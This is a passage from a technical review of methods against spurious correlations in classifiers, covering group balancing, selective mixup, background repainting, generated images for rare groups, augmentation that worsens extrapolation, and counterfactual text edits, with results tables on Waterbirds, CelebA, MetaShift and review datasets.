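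A remaining correlation between the distractor and the label lowers worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy. For example, if the distractor agrees with the label 64.5% of the time, then ρ = 0.29 and the formula gives τ = 0.1, with an accuracy of 93.9% on the majority groups and 89.7% on the minority groups. Average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, while worst-group accuracy falls by 2.4.

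Pan and colleagues choose new data by estimating m₁ and m₂ from a trained model's accuracy on each group, then changing the mix in the direction that raises predicted average accuracy fastest. They compared this method with moving straight towards a balanced mix, using four datasets and three starting mixes for each. After 15 steps, their method had the higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 percentage points. They had picked starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference, so typical gains would be smaller.

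They also trained networks on 343 mixes per dataset. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, the best mixes scored between 95.9% and 96.6% on average, compared with 95.3% for equal groups. Choosing the best of 343 runs favours those that scored well by chance, and when the researchers repeated the best mixes with three random seeds, the range was 95.4% to 96.5%. There is little support for treating equal groups as the only good target, or for calling them a bad one.

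Repeating pictures also did not help with one of their starting mixes, which had 9,000 pictures in groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444. Its ρ was only 0.14, yet worst-group accuracy was 37.6%. Repeating pictures until every group had 6,404 meant using each of the 28 about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy was then 36.6%. Keeping only 454 pictures, in the unequal proportions that the theory recommended, raised it to 84.8%.

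### A case where imbalance helped

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, describe a task on which balanced data gave the worst results. A small transformer received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to determine whether their sum was odd or even. The distractor was whether the largest number was odd or even. In the training set of 16,384 examples, distractor and label agreed at a rate of 50%, 70% or 90%. In the test set they never agreed. The table gives the share of 30 training runs in which the network at some point got all 2,048 test examples right:

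| Network | 50% (ρ = 0) | 70% (ρ = 0.4) | 90% (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The one-layer network behaved as the usual account of spurious correlations predicts, but the two-layer networks did the opposite. Two-layer networks gave similar results when the distractor was the first number instead of the largest. In a version with remainders after division by three, where chance agreement is a third, the larger network did better with a correlation in either direction than with none. It succeeded in 93% of runs at 15% agreement, 0% at 33% and 90% at 50%.

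Chou and Hoang suggest that the network quickly fits the examples in which the distractor agrees with the label, and that the exceptions then dominate training because the gradients of the fitted examples nearly vanish. In the network with two layers and two heads, at 90% agreement, the gradient of the exceptions was on average about 17 times as large as that of the other examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar described the same loss of gradient as an obstacle, because the exceptions in their model were too rare to dominate training.

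Another explanation seems at least as plausible. At 50% agreement the distractor is useless in training, so the network probably fails there because it never learns the sum at all. The largest number is also one of the five in the sum, so a network that has learned to tell whether one number is odd or even has learned part of the real task, whereas learning to detect grass is not part of learning to recognise a cow.

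The result is fragile in other ways too. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs at 90% agreement reached a perfect score, but 15 of them later lost it. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the larger network succeeded in every run on balanced data. Chou and Hoang also kept the training set at the same size throughout, so they did not test subsampling. Their experiment is a counterexample to the rule that less correlation is always better, but it gives little reason to leave a photo collection unbalanced.

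### Labels, second distractors and small groups

Group balancing requires someone to identify the distractor and label it in every training picture. Last-layer retraining needs these labels only for the held-out set, and weighting pictures by a network's own errors needs none in training. But error-based weights also favour pictures that are hard for other reasons, including mislabelled ones. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains wrong labels. If one of the 56 waterbirds on land is really a landbird, group weighting counts that mistake 62 times as heavily as an ordinary picture.

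Balancing one distractor can also strengthen another. Return to the 500 cows and 500 camels, and suppose that some pictures are sunny and the rest cloudy:

| Group | Pictures | Sunny | Left after balancing | Sunny after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 225 | 50 | 25 |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Camels on sand | 450 | 225 | 50 | 25 |

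Before balancing, 55% of the cows and 45% of the camels are in the sun, so the correlation between weather and animal is 0.1. After balancing, 75% of the cows and 25% of the camels are in the sun, and the correlation is 0.5. Balancing removes the correlation between ground and animal but strengthens the one between weather and animal. Pan and colleagues took one of their datasets, UrbanCars, from a 2023 paper about this problem, which has "whac-a-mole dilemma" in its title.

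Balancing both distractors at once requires eight equal groups instead of four, and none can be larger than the smallest group in the data. If only 10 of the 56 waterbirds on land were in the sun, the balanced set would have at most 80 pictures. Holding out a random fifth of the Waterbirds training set to train the last layer also leaves few pictures, even with one distractor. That fifth contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so four equal groups would have about 44 pictures in total.

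Small groups also make the results hard to measure. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Many differences between balancing methods are no larger than that.

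## Augmenting the training data

Subsampling and reweighting work only with the pictures that a dataset already contains, so neither can supply camels on grass if there are none. Augmentation adds altered or synthetic examples. The methods differ in what they do to the table of cows and camels:

| Method | Effect on the table |
|---|---|
| Blend pairs of examples | Adds pictures that lie between two groups |
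| Randomise the distractor, for instance by changing colours or repainting backgrounds | Spreads each animal over many grounds |
| Fill small groups with edited or generated examples | Adds cows on sand and camels on grass |

### Blending existing pictures

Mixup, a technique from 2018, takes two training examples and a random number λ between 0 and 1, and makes a new example

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the label y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

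Blending random pairs of training images and their labels does not reduce a spurious correlation. A blend of 70% cow on grass and 30% camel on sand is 70% cow and 70% grass, so the ground predicts the blended label as well as the animal does. If animal and ground are each coded as ±1 and have a correlation of 0.8 in the original data, their correlation in the blended data is still exactly 0.8.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, choose the pairs more carefully. Their method, LISA, blends either two pictures with the same label and different distractor values (a cow on grass and a cow on sand) or two pictures with the same distractor value and different labels (a cow and a camel on grass). If λ averages one half, ρ is zero in both cases. This is the worst-group accuracy they report, where GroupDRO is a training method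 that keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss:

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | GroupDRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Online comments | 56.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |

Reweighting alone accounts for most of the gain over ERM, and on Waterbirds blending adds only about a point to it.

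LISA needs distractor labels and images from the minority groups. When it pairs waterbirds across backgrounds, it has only 56 images on land to match with 1,057 on water. If there are no camels on grass, it can't blend camels across the two backgrounds, or blend cows and camels that are both on grass. MetaShift, a dataset of photographs, has this problem. In training, the cats are on beds and sofas and the dogs are with benches and bikes, while at test both are on shelves. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 59.8% for LISA on this dataset and 61.3% for ERM.

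### Repainting the background

Yadav and colleagues use image generators to give each animal new surroundings:

1. An object detector finds the animal, and a second model traces its outline.
2. A diffusion model repaints everything outside the outline, once for each of four text prompts. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain and a forest.
3. The researchers paste the original animal back in, and discard pictures in which the detector can no longer find it.
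4. A network learns, without class labels, to give two versions of the same animal similar representations and different animals different ones.
5. The researchers fine-tune this network on the labels, first with equal weight on every group and then with GroupDRO.

Each bird now appears in two water scenes and two land scenes. The number of different waterbirds on land rises from 56 to 1,074. Repeated sampling could not increase this number. If the generator follows its prompts, ρ is zero among the repainted pictures and about 0.15 when the originals are included, compared with 0.87 before.

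Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Most of that gain doesn't require new pictures, since GroupDRO on the original data reached 91.6% and last-layer retraining reached 92.3%. Without the fourth step, accuracy was 89.6%, so the repainted pictures gave no advantage over GroupDRO when used only as extra training examples.

The result on MetaShift is stronger evidence for augmentation. Prompts for dogs in bedrooms and cats in parks filled groups that were empty. Worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for GroupDRO and 78.3% for the best competing method. However, the test set has only 460 pictures, and the results varied by about two points between training runs.

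The method also requires a lot of prior knowledge. Someone has to know that the background is the distractor and write prompts for it, and the final step uses group labels. Ordinary augmentation by cropping and changing colours needs less of it, but Yadav and colleagues point out that it leaves the same scene behind the animal.

### Filling rare groups without distractor labels

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tries to find the rare groups automatically by representing every training picture with CLIP and clustering the pictures within each class. Pictures in the same cluster tend to share the same distractor. In a check on Waterbirds, 94% of pictures had the most common background in their cluster. The figure was 98% for gender in CelebA but only 72% for the four backgrounds in MetaShift.

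The researchers then give each cluster its own new word and fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [cluster word]". They merge clusters whose words end up with similar meanings and generate as many pictures as the original training set contains, sampling small clusters more often. They train the classifier on the original and generated pictures together, then retrain its last layer on a separate generated set with equal numbers from each merged cluster.

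The table shows worst-group accuracy. The ranges cover three sizes of the generated set for the last layer:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the original data | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generated pictures from a generic prompt | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With SAGE's generated pictures | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original data, last layer retrained on generated pictures | 84.1–88.6% | 79.5–82.6% | 62.6–73.4% |
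| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Best earlier method without distractor labels | 88.7% | 78.0% | 73.5% |

Filling the rare groups in the training set adds only 4 to 6 points by itself. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer on a balanced set. Hill and colleagues found the same with real pictures. Someone without distractor labels can't measure worst-group accuracy, so they would have trouble choosing the best size for the balanced set. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

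#### Correlations that a generator adds

Most waterbirds in pictures from the web are probably on water, so a generator trained on those pictures may reproduce the correlation when given the prompt "a photo of a waterbird". The drop from 73.2% to 70.5% with generic prompts is consistent with this, but it comes from a single random seed, and ERM results on Waterbirds varied by about four points between runs. Luo and colleagues did not count how often each background appeared in the generic pictures.

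Generated pictures can also cause trouble when their content is correct, because a network may be able to recognise them as generated. Adding 3,314 generated landbirds on water and 1,001 generated waterbirds on land to Waterbirds makes each kind of bird equally common on both backgrounds, so ρ is zero. But every generated picture shows an unusual combination, so a network could predict the bird that matches the background in real pictures and the other bird in generated ones. This rule misclassifies only the 240 real minority pictures in the training data, the same ones a background classifier gets wrong in the original data, and it fails on real waterbirds on land at test time.

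SAGE is partly exposed to this problem because it generates more pictures for rare clusters. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains first on balanced generated pictures and then on real ones, to keep the network from learning such artefacts. Repainting every picture with the same set of backgrounds is safer in this respect because the repainted pictures show common and unusual combinations equally often.

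### Correct labels that make extrapolation worse

In the zero-shot condition, the training set has 500 cows and 500 camels, all on sand. If someone changes the background of 250 cows to grass to help the network cope with grass, every label is still correct, but the training set now has partial exposure. A camel on grass becomes harder to classify, as it did in the kernel model.

If the same person also repaints 250 camels, all four groups have 250 pictures and ρ is zero. The training data now includes camels on grass, so a kernel model that fits its training data classifies the test camel on grass correctly. A developer could accidentally augment only one class, for example by generating extra pictures just for the rarer one.

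Dasgupta and colleagues relate this effect to earlier work on adversarial training, which adds copies of the training pictures, slightly altered to fool the current network. Adversarial training makes networks more robust to such alterations but often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that accuracy can fall even if every added label is correct and the model can represent the true function.

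#### A staircase and a smooth curve

The main illustration is a staircase function, whose true value at t is t rounded down. The test inputs are the multiples of 0.5 from 0 to 9.5.

1. The training set contains t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. The model is a cubic spline, a curve made of joined cubic pieces. It picks the curve with the least total curvature that passes through every training point, just as a smallest-norm classifier picks the smallest weights.
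3. The smoothest curve through these points is a straight line. It is correct at every whole number up to 9 and 0.5 too high at the half steps.
4. Now add t = 4.5 with its correct label, 4. The curve has to return to the same height half a step later, so it rises slightly after 4 and is already falling when it reaches 4.5.
5. Beyond the last training point nothing constrains the curve, and the least curvature means no curvature. It therefore continues in a straight line at whatever slope it has reached.

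Working out the smoothest curve gives these predictions:

| Added point | Slope beyond the last training point | Prediction at t = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 4.5, labelled 4 | −0.18 | 3.2 |
| 3.5, labelled 3 | 2.57 | 16.9 |

The added point corrects an error of 0.5 at one place and creates an error of almost 6 at another. Adding the point t = 6 with the label 6 would not change the fit, because the line already passes through that point.

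#### The condition for harm

A linear example with three inputs shows when this happens. The true label is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). The smallest-norm weights that fit it are (0, 0, θ₃). If we add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, θ₁ + θ₂, the smallest-norm solution splits this sum equally between the first two weights, making each (θ₁ + θ₂)/2.

If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, both weights become 0.5. The first has moved closer to its true value, but the second was exactly right before and is now wrong. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the test inputs. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of x₁ and x₂ at test, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated. The squared error was λ₁ and is now (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, so the added example does harm if λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. For any θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, the condition is

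λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

In general, split the original error in the weights into a part v that the added examples correct and a part w that remains. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test inputs (centred on zero), the squared error falls by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term can't be negative. The second is negative when v and w cancelled each other on typical test inputs before augmentation. Augmentation does harm when the negative second term outweighs the first. In the staircase, correcting the height of one step changes the slope of the whole curve, which strongly affects predictions on test inputs far beyond the training data.

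Raghunathan and colleagues prove that augmentation is safe in linear regression if the test inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the original and added examples together determine all the weights. Whitening, which helped linear classifiers on fixed features, is meant to create the first condition. Adding a single example is also safe if it lies along one of the principal directions of the test inputs.

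The harm should also shrink as the training set grows, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy lost to adversarial training did. With the full training set, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. Augmentation with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%.

As a remedy, the researchers used the ordinary model to label extra unlabelled pictures, then trained a second model on both these and the altered copies. This raised accuracy after adversarial training to 91.8%. In the staircase example, the straight line would label inputs up to 9.5, which would stop the second curve from bending away. The same approach might protect a zero-shot model when someone adds pictures of cows on grass, if unlabelled pictures of both animals on grass are available, but the experiments did not include such distractors.

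### Counterfactual edits to text

In text, the discriminant is often easier to change than the distractor. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. For example, a negative review of a horror film became a positive review of the same film. A word that the crowdworkers leave alone, such as "horror", then occurs equally often with both labels, so its ρ is zero in the combined data even if nobody has identified it as a distractor.

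The table compares a training set of 1,707 original reviews plus their edited versions with a training set of the same total size containing only original reviews. The Bi-LSTM is a small network that processes text in both directions, and BERT is a larger model pretrained on other text.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
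| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Bi-LSTM, with edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The second column overstates the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers produced both the test edits and the training edits. The last three columns are better evidence, since their texts were not part of the editing. BERT gained less than the Bi-LSTM, perhaps because pretraining had already weakened its reliance on such words.

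#### Features that the editors leave alone

Sentences usually contain several features that can determine the label, but an editor changes only one or two of them. Setting ρ to zero for every unedited word therefore makes the other features look as irrelevant as "horror".

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference in which the premise describes two children eating a pizza. An editor turns "The two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", and a model trained on this pair learns to rely on the verb. It may fail to detect the contradiction in "The three children are eating", which a model trained on ordinary data might detect.

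They also analyse a linear model in which the discriminant features and the distractor are equally strong in training, and the distractor is unrelated to the label at test. They measure error as the mean squared difference from a model that ignores the distractor. The error is 0.17 without augmentation. It falls to 0.03 if the edited features carry nine tenths of the discriminant's squared strength, but rises to 0.30 if they carry only a quarter.

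To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted existing edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs. These are the accuracies on test examples with four types of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
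| Replaced words only | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words only | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each kind of edit improved accuracy on test examples of the same kind and reduced it on the others. Broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, reduced accuracy less. But on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words helped with every type of edit tested.

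Editors can also strengthen a correlation. Many produced contradictions by adding "not", which was already a common sign of contradiction in the original data. On sentence pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose as the researchers included more types of edit. But the advantage over ordinary data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples, probably because additional edits mostly repeated the same few types while additional ordinary sentences introduced new features. To make the edits more varied, *CORE* (2022) retrieves passages from a large body of text as material for them, and reports improvements of up to 4.5% on inference and 6.2% on sentiment over standard augmentation.

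### What each method needs and can reach

Subsampling and augmentation require different knowledge, and only some methods can fill an empty group:

| Method | What someone has to know | Can it fill an empty group? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling to equal groups | The distractor's value in every training example | No |
| LISA | The distractor's value in every training example | No |
| Repainted backgrounds | Which part of the picture is the distractor, and what to replace it with | Yes |
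| SAGE | Only the labels, provided that CLIP groups pictures by the distractor | No, because it starts from clusters within each class |
| Counterfactual text edits | How to change the label | Yes, for features that the editors leave alone |

When every group has some examples, subsampling has the advantage of using only real data. It is also cheap, whereas Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edit, and editing a review took about five minutes. When a group is empty, subsampling can help only by discarding a neighbouring group. Adding examples of the missing combination is more direct, as long as they are realistic.

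The published figures for generative methods are too inconsistent to rank them precisely. For DDB, a 2025 method that also repaints parts of pictures, Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds, while Yadav and colleagues list 88.4%. That difference is larger than the gap between either paper's own method and its strongest competitor on that dataset.
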